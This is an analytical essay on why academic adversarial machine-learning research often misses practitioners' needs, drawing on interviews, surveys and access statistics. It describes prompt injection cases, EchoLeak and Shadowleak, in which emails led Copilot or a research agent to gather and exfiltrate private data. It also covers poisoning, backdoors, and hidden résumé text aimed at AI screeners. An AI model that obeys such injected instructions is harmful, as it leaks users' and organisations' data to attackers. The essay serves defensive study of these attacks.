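# The gap between academic AI security research and what security practitioners need

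## Two communities and the claim of a gap between them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 references in the field on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024. Since at least 2018, some researchers in the field have argued that much of this work does little for practitioners, the people who build, run or secure AI systems inside organisations.

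### Attacks and threat models

The field's standard illustration is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, a neural network that labels images, after shifting its pixels by an amount too small for a person to see. GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", the pair of labels that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces. The altered image x′ comes from one formula:

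x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, which measures how wrong a network with parameters θ is about an image x whose true label is y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel raises the loss. The attack moves each pixel by a small step ε in that direction. This takes little computation because it needs only one backward pass through the network, but the attacker needs the parameters θ to run it. In a separate test in the same paper, a network of another design misclassified 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

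Prompt injection requires no such calculation. It is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions, and it works because the model reads instructions and data in the same stream. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security demonstrated an attack, EchoLeak, on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's internal content. According to the reconstruction in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outsider sent an email, which Copilot retrieved. Copilot followed the instructions in the email, collected data from elsewhere in the organisation, and encoded it in a web request that the outsider could observe. The victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the service and reported no known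 exploitation against customers. A paper on the case, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system, which is fair if "real-world" refers to the product rather than the attackers, who were researchers.

The panda is an example of evasion, in which an attacker changes an input so that a trained model handles it wrongly. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data to degrade the model or to plant a backdoor, a trigger that later produces an output of the attacker's choice. A backdoor usually requires control of both the training data and the input that carries the trigger. Model stealing, which NIST calls model extraction, copies a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. Privacy attacks recover training records or reveal whether a given record was among them. Language models are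 also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is indirect when the hostile text arrives in a document, web page or tool output, as in EchoLeak, and to jailbreaks, inputs by which a user makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists three goals: disrupting a service, making it give wrong results, and extracting confidential information. A white-box attacker can see the model's parameters, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and other attackers have partial knowledge. Attackers may also be able to control training data, labels, source code, model parameters or inputs, or to submit queries up to a limit called the query budget. The taxonomy calls black-box attacks the most practical and says white-box attacks are studied to test a system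 against the worst case. Researchers use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they are meant to beat, for the same reason.

Researchers report the results of such tests as an attack success rate (the share of attempts or targets on which the attack achieves its goal) or as robust accuracy (the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a stated limit). A team that runs a filter on live traffic also watches the filter's false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags or blocks.

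### What each community works for

An academic researcher needs a result that is new, that holds beyond one product and that other people can measure. Public benchmarks suit these needs well because two groups that never meet can test on the same images and compare robust accuracy to a decimal place. Products are poorly suited to them, for reasons that a working group gave at a 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. The group noted in the seminar's report, *Security of Machine Learning*, edited by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, that most production systems (models in real use, together with the filters, logs, rules and people around them) are closed to outsiders. Testing one without consent can bring legal trouble. Getting consent can take months and require a non-disclosure agreement, and the developers may update the system before the experiment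 ends.

The reward for attacking a real system is also small. Once the vendor has patched the flaw, nobody can reproduce the attack or publish a better one. The group cited four papers that attacked real systems, each with fewer than 60 citations by July 2022. It picked those papers by hand, compared them with no others, and called its explanation a conjecture, though the explanation fits the incentives. One member, Giovanni Apruzzese, told the seminar about a related pressure: reviewers know the benchmarks and ask harder questions about unfamiliar data. Leading security conferences had rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers found details about its datasets missing, although he had put them in the appendix.

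A security team starts from risk, which NIST's taxonomy defines by how far an event threatens the organisation and how severe the outcome would be. Ranking problems by likelihood times loss can produce priorities that look odd to a researcher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects ten stolen-password incidents a year at $20,000 each, and one sophisticated evasion of its fraud model per decade at $500,000. The expected loss is $200,000 a year from stolen passwords and $50,000 from evasion. If better login controls are also the cheaper fix, the fraud model can wait, even if its weakness is interesting to researchers.

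The team must also notice and respond to the attacks that get through, a separate problem that robust accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Shadowleak, a later attack in the style of EchoLeak, in which a crafted email led ChatGPT's research agent to send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request left from the provider's servers, so the logs on the victim's browser and devices could lack any trace of it. Response can also make a weak model good enough. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a social media site that bans an uploader at the first prohibited picture and lets users flag what the classifier misses.

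### How the claim took shape

That 2018 paper is also the most thorough early statement of the gap, and it came from researchers. Four of its five authors worked at Google Brain, including Ian Goodfellow, co-author of the panda paper. The five authors examined defence papers that cite security as their motive and found the same unstated rules in well over fifty of them. Under these rules, the attacker receives a random image from the data and may add a change δ whose size, measured by a norm over the pixels, is at most ε. The attacker picks the δ that raises the loss most, and the defence's score depends on how many images the model then misclassifies.

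Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to follow these rules. They sorted attackers by the inputs they could submit and looked for a real example of each type of attacker.

| Constraint on the attacker | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a screen |
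| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required payload | Spam; malware that must still run |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The empty cell is the one closest to the rules that the defence papers used. The popular motivating stories did not justify those rules either. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The paper also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences it reviewed lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

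They backed the argument with a small experiment on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits. The leading defence on MNIST had survived many attempts to break it under rules that allowed only small changes to an image. When they altered only background pixels, but by any amount, its accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit also worked, with a median of six queries and no access to the model's parameters. The defence's designers had never claimed that it would withstand large changes, so the result does not refute it. But the result does show that robustness under one set of rules is little evidence of robustness under another, even on a problem as simple as reading digits.

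The paper argues from examples, and its authors call their scenarios sketches that may miss facts about the systems concerned. They also exempt some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which started from real attackers. Goodfellow disagreed in print with part of his own paper. He argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and carry them over to other models, and that gradient-based attacks find errors very predictably. He also defended research on small changes as basic research that may later bear on security. That defence seems right to me, but it means giving up the claim that the work protects anything now.

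Readers took the critique further than the paper itself did. *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about the paper, summarized it as saying that most adversarial-example research is not useful, and advised anyone protecting a model to worry first about "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things". Two years later, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems, or to models outside vision.

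Hyrum Anderson, then an architect in a Microsoft group working on trustworthy machine learning, made the complaint from the practitioners' side in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021), a talk at USENIX's Enigma conference on 2 February 2021. He noted that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers in six years, yet almost 90% of the companies and government bodies in a recent survey said they were not equipped to protect their models. These figures do not prove that the research fails practitioners, since an organisation can be unequipped because it lacks staff or has never looked into the matter. Two of the three gaps Anderson listed concern organisations, in that models outside security products get little security attention and most organisations that do worry do not know where to begin. Only the third, that academic tools and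 techniques often fail to translate to business needs, is a complaint about research. He also drew on an exercise in which a Microsoft team attacked the company's own machine-learning systems, and reported that access control and permissions were still the most significant safeguard.

The Dagstuhl seminar of 10–15 July 2022 brought both groups together. Kathrin Grosse presented interviews and a survey of practitioners, and much of the discussion concerned the effect of research on the real world. Some attendees from industry repeatedly remarked that "Real attackers guess", meaning that attackers try things until something works, which usually takes less effort than optimising an input against a model. The remark is reported, without names or numbers, in slides by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, the paper that grew out of the seminar.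 In the slides, Apruzzese and colleagues are more cautious than the paper's title about whether real attackers compute gradients, writing "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Three claims inside one

By this point "the gap" covered several complaints that need different evidence. Three of them can be true or false independently:

1. Papers assume the wrong attackers.
2. Papers evaluate attacks and defences in ways that do not predict performance in the field.
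3. Practitioners cannot use the defences that papers publish.

Evidence on the claim about attackers comes from comparisons of assumed with actual access, records of real attacks, and practitioners' accounts of the attacks they have faced. Each source is incomplete. Incident records, for example, include only the attacks that somebody noticed. The slogan about gradients also oversimplifies the claim. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers of network intrusion detectors have neither the model's gradients nor a way to query it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who keeps the search procedure of a gradient-based attack but picks candidate changes at random. This attacker never computes a gradient but still needs some model's response to each attempt, so access to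 feedback may matter more than access to gradients. A white-box test that no real attacker could run can still be a sound test of the worst case, as long as the paper presents it as one.

A paper can model the right attackers and still mislead about performance. Fabio Pierazzi gave the Dagstuhl seminar an example from Android malware, where the hostile samples are real. Researchers had often mixed old and new samples when they split their data for training and testing. Biggio and colleagues record that the performance of even the best classifiers decays quickly when they are trained only on past samples and tested on later ones. The evidence that papers mislead about performance comes from audits of their experimental design and from re-tests of published defences with stronger attacks. Gilmer and colleagues cited 18 defences that later work had found weaker than reported. They also cited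 papers in which a defence scored better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, a sign that the test was incomplete. A re-test can show that a published figure was too high, but not how well the defence would perform in the field, where the attackers and the surrounding system are different.

A defence may work as published and still be unusable because it slows a service down, lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs or blocks too many legitimate users. Inventories of production systems show which protections organisations have adopted, and interviews can suggest why they passed over the others. Non-use alone is weak evidence that a defence is unusable, because a team may never have heard of it or may face no attack that calls for it. Histories of research that reached deployed systems are a more direct test of the claim that practitioners cannot use academic defences. A single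 adopted defence refutes that claim in its general form, but leaves open how common such cases are and what they share.

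## What practitioners say in interviews and surveys

Since 2020, several research groups have asked practitioners which attacks worry them, which they have encountered and how they have responded. The early studies mostly reached people who build models. People who defend networks took part in larger numbers only later, when researchers had shifted their questions to language models.

### The attacks that 28 organisations feared

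In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Most were in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. At each organisation, the interviewers, all from Microsoft, spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs.

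All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems was important. Six, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it, and five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, apparently because it includes the three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Hyrum Anderson, also of Microsoft, probably drew on these interviews when he quoted "almost 90%" in his 2021 talk, since both figures are close to that.

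The interviewers then went through a list of eleven attacks and asked each organisation to pick the one that would affect it most.

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion (reconstructing training data from the model) | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | 3 |
| Adversarial examples | 2 |
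| Five others, including attacks on the supply chain | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, but each of the 28 organisations had only one, so at least one count is wrong. A single vote would not change which attack came first. Evasion, the subject of the panda experiment and of most academic work at the time, received two votes. This only weakly supports the claim that papers study the wrong attackers, because the organisations chose the attack that would hurt most, which may not be the most likely. Kumar and colleagues also suspect that some organisations voted for poisoning because they remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse. One financial firm mentioned Tay.

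The zero for the supply chain is odd, because 26 of the 28 organisations built their models with a third-party framework or bought machine learning as a service. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch had already been tested against these attacks. One customer of a machine-learning service expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. So at least some organisations did nothing because they thought a supplier had already dealt with the problem.

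### How practitioners picture an attack

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, tried to find out how practitioners reason about attacks. They interviewed 15 people at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a real project, sketched its pipeline on a digital whiteboard and talked about possible threats to it. The interviewers brought up particular attacks only at the end. (The printed interview dates, April to July 2019, cannot be right if, as the authors also write, COVID-19 forced the interviews online.)

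The participants often mixed attacks on models with other security problems. Somebody might start a sentence talking about evasion and end it talking about cryptographic keys. Some of this was surely confusion, which is how Bieringer and colleagues treat it, but a team protecting a product has good reason to think about keys and models together, since an attacker with the right key may be able to replace the model. The participants also talked about whole workflows, sometimes with several models, whereas most academic papers isolate one model. The workflow view fits EchoLeak, in which the attacker needed an email, a retrieval step and a web request as well as a vulnerable model.

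More than a third of the participants felt insecure about attacks on machine learning, and the interviews found evidence of semi-automated fraud against deployed systems. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said their company's checklist for models included performance, and six said it included security. Nine had doctorates. Two multinational companies, the first approached for the study, refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

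A survey by Boenisch and colleagues measured awareness on a larger scale. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) put its size at 72 participants in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, while Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) put it at 83 in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Both papers report that the survey found low awareness of security among people who work with machine learning, which Kakkad and colleagues attribute to teams putting functionality first. Bieringer and colleagues point out that the awareness score covers privacy and conventional security as well as attacks on models, so a low score could come from knowing little about any of the three.

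### Attacks that practitioners report

Grosse and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever experienced a circumvention of their AI-based systems or workflows, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. When asked for a short description, only five of the 24, or 3.6% of the full sample, described attacks on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described other security incidents such as hijacked computers mining cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

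Three of those five cases concerned evasion. In one, job seekers had spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. In the other two, respondents reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two cases concerned poisoning. One was vague, and in the other, workers hired to label training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling. That leaves three apparently deliberate attacks among 139 people, or about 2%. The share would be about 14% if every unclear reply and every data breach were also counted as an attack on a model.

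The count probably misses some attacks, because people did not always recognise them. When later asked about membership inference, one participant described users who tested comments to learn which ones would trigger the abuse and spam filters, then shared what they had learned. This is evasion by trial and error, similar to the guessing that industry attendees at Dagstuhl attributed to real attackers.

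The researchers asked participants to name the most pressing security challenges in their daily work before mentioning any attack. They tagged data problems 52 times in the answers, conventional security 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. They also included an invented attack among the real ones, in which altered training data deletes a model that has not been trained yet. Participants rated it clearly less relevant than the real attacks, so most of them were not answering without thinking. But some reported high concern about it, which is a reason to be careful with any survey that counts how many people are worried.

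Grosse and colleagues then looked for what predicts the number of protective measures in an organisation, from zero to seven. Three factors were statistically significant: having experienced a circumvention (p = 0.012), expecting to become a target (p = 0.013) and AI maturity, meaning longer or more extensive use of AI (p = 0.004). Organisation size was not significant. Organisations may adopt protections once they have a reason to, but because the survey took only one measurement, the influence could also run the other way, since a team with an incident-response process is more likely to notice an incident. The measures were practices such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response, so the result is little evidence about the uptake of defences from academic papers.

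### Why defences are missing

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of the organisational causes. The researchers recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on the freelancing platform Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The job advertisement did not mention security, so it did not selectively attract people with a special interest in it. Nearly half of the participants had never heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had implemented any defence against it. The causes the researchers found form a sequence, and a project can stop at any point in it.

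1. Nobody asks for a defence. Participants learned what their projects, compliance courses and degrees required, and this almost never included attacks on models. Only one, a defence contractor, recalled an assigned task that did.
2. The learning material suits researchers. Participants found papers hard to follow and harder to apply, while podcasts and blogs dwelt on attacks and left out remedies. The contractor guessed that one practitioner in ten could read the papers.
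3. Teams neither test for attacks nor watch for them. One participant had evaluated a model for such weaknesses before release. None monitored a running model for attacks, although some tracked its accuracy or compared new data with last month's, which might catch a crude attempt at poisoning.
4. Teams misjudge their exposure. One participant's company offered its models through an exposed interface, yet he or she believed that adversarial examples required access to the company's back end. Some attacks need only the ability to send queries.
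5. Nobody owns the problem. Modellers did not know how colleagues had gathered the data, data engineers did not know how modellers would use it, and several participants had no contact with the security team. When the interviewers asked who should protect the model, participants named security staff, the IT department, web developers and the owner of the company.
6. Defence competes with deadlines, budgets and accuracy. The contractor put the price of adequate expertise at three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year. Another participant said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because errors cost it money.
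7. Those willing to act look for something ready-made. They would search for a Python package or a function from their cloud provider, and none of them knew of one.

Most participants stopped long before the last step, so their objections about lost accuracy were mostly predictions about defences they had never tried. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why research does not reach practitioners than of whether it would work for them if it did. Among the few direct complaints, one engineer said that reproducing the results of research papers "is never straightforward", and another participant rarely saw a paper discuss whether its technique was feasible in practice.

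The missing package is also partly a problem of awareness. Kumar and colleagues had already listed three toolkits for testing models against attacks in 2020: CleverHans, SecML and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. A team stuck at the third step could have started with one of these, though a testing toolkit is not a finished defence.

Mink and colleagues assume that these attacks are a real threat to industry and that the missing defences need an explanation. This is doubtful for some of their participants. Several forecast sales, finances or demand from a company's own records. An outsider would struggle to reach such data and would often gain little by altering it, so leaving the model undefended may be the right decision. The researchers also set out to identify barriers, not to measure how common each one is, so the figure of 20 out of 21 describes their sample and is not an estimate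 of the rate across industry.

### What changed with language models

When researchers moved on to language models, they began to include security staff in their studies. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people at 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. All worked in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems and respond to intrusions. They included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses.

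The interviews mainly concerned language models as tools for security work. Participants rated over-reliance the highest of five risks, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may miss a real intrusion. The researchers had not listed attacks on the model itself, but participants repeatedly raised prompt injection and data poisoning, and many expressed strong concern. One analyst said no reliable defence against prompt injection existed yet. An engineer rated the risk high for publicly accessible models and lower for private ones.

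This is a large change in attention from 2020, when the analyst found such attacks futuristic. Some of the change comes from recruitment, since the study advertised for people with experience of language models. Much of the concern was also based on demonstrations or expectations. The most concrete discovery came from a red teamer, who found a misconfigured Copilot that gave access to all employees' salaries. This was a permissions failure that a conventional security review could also have caught.

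Other problems had changed less. A red teamer asked for incident-response playbooks for attacks on language models, and Kumar and colleagues had noted the lack of such playbooks for machine learning six years earlier. Practitioners also still depended on suppliers. All but one of the participants distrusted the companies that provide the models, mainly over sensitive data, and many saw self-hosting as the remedy. Yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their operations centres.

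*The State of AI Security* (Loukides, October 2026) reports on a survey of security professionals by O'Reilly, a publisher and training company. According to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026), 209 people responded in September, and only 11% were worried about prompt injection. Data leaking through commercial AI tools and staff trusting unchecked AI output were each a main concern for 49%. In the past year, 55% had encountered phishing messages written by AI, but only a quarter counted these among their top concerns. Loukides suggests that respondents were less concerned because phishing is familiar, employees are trained to deal with it, and filters catch many of the messages.

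Loukides thinks that 11% is too low. He points to a study in which roughly one résumé in a hundred contained hidden text intended to fool AI systems. The study shows that people try prompt injection, but it doesn't measure how much harm results. At that rate, an employer who receives 10,000 résumés would face about 100 attempts, and a successful one might win an unsuitable candidate an interview. The same trick could do far more harm against an agent that can read a mailbox and send web requests, as in EchoLeak.

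The O'Reilly result and the interviews in operations centres may conflict less than they seem to. Respondents named only their top concerns, so the 89% who did not name prompt injection may still have considered it harmful. Asked about agents, respondents worried most about excessive permissions or the lack of an obvious owner. Permissions largely determine how much damage an injected instruction can do, so security staff may well worry about the consequences of prompt injection without choosing it by name. Many leaks also need no attacker, and more than half of the respondents said that colleagues at least occasionally put sensitive data into AI tools the company had not approved.

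In 2026, Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI, including agents. Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, writes that respondents most often used general-purpose tools and processes they already had, followed by features built into AI and cloud services, controls their organisations had built themselves, and finally specialised AI-security products. The parts that make agents possible were the least likely to have dedicated controls: the layer that connects a model to its tools, the data passing through the agent as it works, and the credentials it acts with. When asked what worried them, respondents most often named the data and the credentials.

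This ranking may mean that specialised defences do not meet practitioners' needs, or that security teams have started with what they own and will buy more later. The answers about responsibility are easier to interpret. The head of security or a central security team was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One respondent in eight said that several leaders shared the responsibility with no primary owner, and another one in eight said that their organisation had not settled it. So about a quarter reported no single owner. Responsibility was less vague than Mink and colleagues found, but the two samples differ too much to conclude that the situation has improved.

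Skills gaps are even harder to track over time. O'Reilly (2024) reported that 33.9% of more than 1,300 technology professionals saw a shortage of AI security skills. In the 2026 survey, only 7% said they had no skills gap. These figures do not form a trend because the earlier question covered only AI security skills, while the later one covered any skills gap. O'Reilly also sells training, so it has an interest in both results.

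Three other recent figures come with a product to sell or a very broad definition:

- NetFoundry, which sells secure network access, found that 15% of its respondents were very confident that existing tools could protect AI deployments. More than a third struggled to monitor agents, according to Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* (2026).
- The security vendor Darktrace reported, in *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), that 92% of security professionals were concerned about the impact of AI agents.
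- Hale (2026), in *Many companies deploying AI often end up with much bigger security issues*, relayed a finding that four in five had experienced "an AI security incident or vulnerability".

The last figure counts both organisations that suffered an attack and organisations that found a weakness. Grosse and colleagues asked a narrower question, and their 17.3% still fell to 3.6% once they read the descriptions. Darktrace's 92% could include people who worry about leaks, costs, mistakes or their jobs. It doesn't contradict O'Reilly's 11%, because the two surveys asked about different things.

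### What low concern can mean

Low concern about attacks on models has at least three possible explanations: the risk is low, practitioners do not know about it, or attacks happen and nobody notices. Self-reported attack rates cannot easily separate the first from the last. Leaving false alarms aside, the share of practitioners who report an attack is

r = a × d

where a is the share whose systems somebody has attacked and d is the chance that a practitioner notices and recognises the attack. The survey by Grosse and colleagues gives r = 3.6%. If practitioners catch nine attacks in ten, then a is 4%. If they catch one in ten, a is 36%. Nobody has measured d, but the interviews suggest that it is low for many teams. None of the 21 people in Mink and colleagues' study monitored for attacks, and Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to them.

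Some attacks must also be easier to notice than others. Fraud eventually shows up in the accounts, and users complain about spam campaigns that get past the filter. But someone who copies a model through ordinary-looking queries may leave nothing that anyone would think to investigate. A lack of reports from practitioners is therefore better evidence against frequent, costly evasion than against model stealing or the extraction of private data.

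Lack of knowledge explains some of the low concern. Grosse and colleagues found that people who reported more prior knowledge, especially of adversarial machine learning, were more concerned about individual attacks. Having encountered a circumvention did not predict concern about any of these attacks. Knowledge seems to have shaped concern more than experience did, although few participants had encountered an attack, and a modest effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 139.

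A survey published by Kakkad and colleagues in February 2026 had similar results. Education and work experience in security were significantly associated with concern about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035), while a background in machine learning was not. But the survey had only 12 participants, recruited through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and a university's alumni board. Work experience in machine learning narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056), and in a group this small, one person's answer could change whether a result is significant. Recruitment also began too early for the results to represent opinion in 2026.

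A link between knowledge of a threat and concern about it does not prove that the concern is justified. People who have studied a threat may overestimate it, and some may have studied it because they face it. The findings about monitoring and ownership are more reliable than those about concern, because practitioners can know whether anyone monitors a model or who would be responsible for a breach without being able to judge the risk.

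The samples are small and mostly from Europe and the United States. Most participants in the studies before 2024 built models for a living, so their low concern is poor evidence of what security teams think. Volunteers filled in the larger surveys, and some checks on who they were look light. For example, O'Reilly's *Security & AI Practitioner Survey*, a web form that may be the one behind the October report, screens people by asking whether cybersecurity is part of their job.

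Self-selection does not always weaken the finding of low concern. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through an online community for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose members presumably care more than most about attacks on models. Nine people they contacted declined after seeing the questionnaire because they felt they knew too little, had not been exposed to the topic or found it irrelevant to their field. Both facts should have raised measured concern. Even so, about half of the participants rated the likelihood of an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months as low or very low, and only 17.2% rated it as high or very high.

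The practitioners' reasons for dismissing particular attacks are the best evidence that some of their low concern is justified. The most common argument against poisoning, made by 14 people, was that no outsider could reach the training data. Eleven said the same about the inputs that an evasion attack would have to change. Others thought that no attacker would bother, or that their application gave an attacker nothing to work with. A few were plainly confused and argued that their test inputs were safe because their training data was good. The claims about access are factual and can be checked system by system. A later survey of 271 practitioners asked about such access directly.

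## Whether real systems give attackers the access that papers assume

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) listed the access that six of the most studied attacks require and asked practitioners whether outsiders have that access to their systems. Three of them also ran the earlier survey of 139 practitioners. Between April and July 2023, the team used social media, personal contacts and online communities to recruit 271 people who work directly with models or data. Each person answered for a single project. About half (51.7%) had models in production. Many of the others were still building or evaluating theirs, so some answers describe plans.

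### What each attack needs

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | Respondents whose systems allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alter training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Alter training data and later submit an input with the trigger | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Submit inputs and see the model's parameters | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Submit inputs, and usually see the outputs | 34.6% |
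| Model stealing | Submit inputs and see the outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Submit inputs and see the outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (deducing a property of the training data) | See the model's parameters | 4.8% |

The table has seven rows because evasion appears twice. In the two most common arrangements, outsiders could submit inputs and see outputs (32.8%) or had no access at all (25.1%).

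These are shares of all 271 people, including those who skipped a question. Grosse and colleagues don't report how many replies are missing for either evasion figure, but 25.1% of participants left at least one of the four main access questions blank. Excluding all of those participants would raise white-box evasion to at most 5.5%, which is still rare, and black-box evasion to at most 46%.

The definition of an outsider matters more than the missing replies. The researchers classed clients as insiders, along with employees, and counted only access open to third parties. Under this definition, a fraudster who opens an account to probe a bank's fraud model is an insider. If respondents followed it, the figures leave out many attackers who signed up as clients. For poisoning, respondents were asked whether third parties could access the training data, so some of the 6.6% may let outsiders read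 the data but not change it.

### Training data

Most respondents (71.6%) said their training data was inaccessible to third parties, and 6.6% said it was accessible. The remaining 21.8%, which the study does not break down further, either kept the data under access control or gave no answer.

"Inaccessible" describes the finished dataset, but an attacker may be able to reach its sources. Of the people who called their training data inaccessible, 47.1% used no public data, but about 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and one in ten took more than three quarters. An attacker can plant material on a website that the company later collects without entering the company's systems.

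Grosse and colleagues compared the share of survey respondents' training data that comes from public sources with the share that attack papers alter. The papers' figures came from an existing literature review. Of its 16 poisoning papers, 13 altered 10% to 30% of the data and three altered more. Of its 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30%. Among respondents, 30.3% used no public data, 20.4% used some but less than 10%, and fewer than 10.7% used 10% to 30%. For this question, 20.7% of replies were missing.

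The questionnaire may exaggerate how rare the middle range is. Its answer options jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a respondent with 20% public data had no correct answer to choose. The case against the papers' assumption holds either way, because public data is only an upper limit on what an outsider can alter. An attacker who controls a few websites controls a small fraction of everything a company collects, so even someone whose data is half public is unlikely to face an attacker who can alter a fifth of it. Grosse and colleagues do cite several papers that alter much less, under 3%.

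Attackers may have more access through third-party models than the papers assume. Almost half of respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned such models, which means training them further on their own data. About a quarter (24.3%) used no third-party models, though the study doesn't report how many replies were missing for this question. A supplier, or someone who tampers with a supplier's model, can plant a backdoor without touching the customer's data. Twelve of the 32 backdoor papers studied this route.

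### An attack that needs 500 queries

A black-box attacker has to learn about the model from its answers. One crude method is to change one number in the input, see how the model's confidence changes, and repeat this for every number. This gives an estimate of the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so a single estimate takes about 3,072 queries, and an attack may need many estimates. Researchers have tried to reduce the number of queries. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, attributes the efficiency of several leading methods to a surrogate, which is the attacker's own model and supplies a first guess at the gradient.

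Grosse and colleagues compare the number of queries such attacks need with the number that respondents allow. The figures for evasion come from *Back in Black* (2021), which surveys 20 papers on black-box attacks. The comparison includes 11 of those papers.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
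| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – | – |

Suppose an evasion attack needs 500 queries. The 24.1% of sampled systems that allow at least 1,000 queries (7.4 + 1.1 + 15.6) are exposed. Some of the 4.8% that allow between 100 and 1,000 are exposed too, depending on their limits, so the total is between 24.1% and 28.9%.

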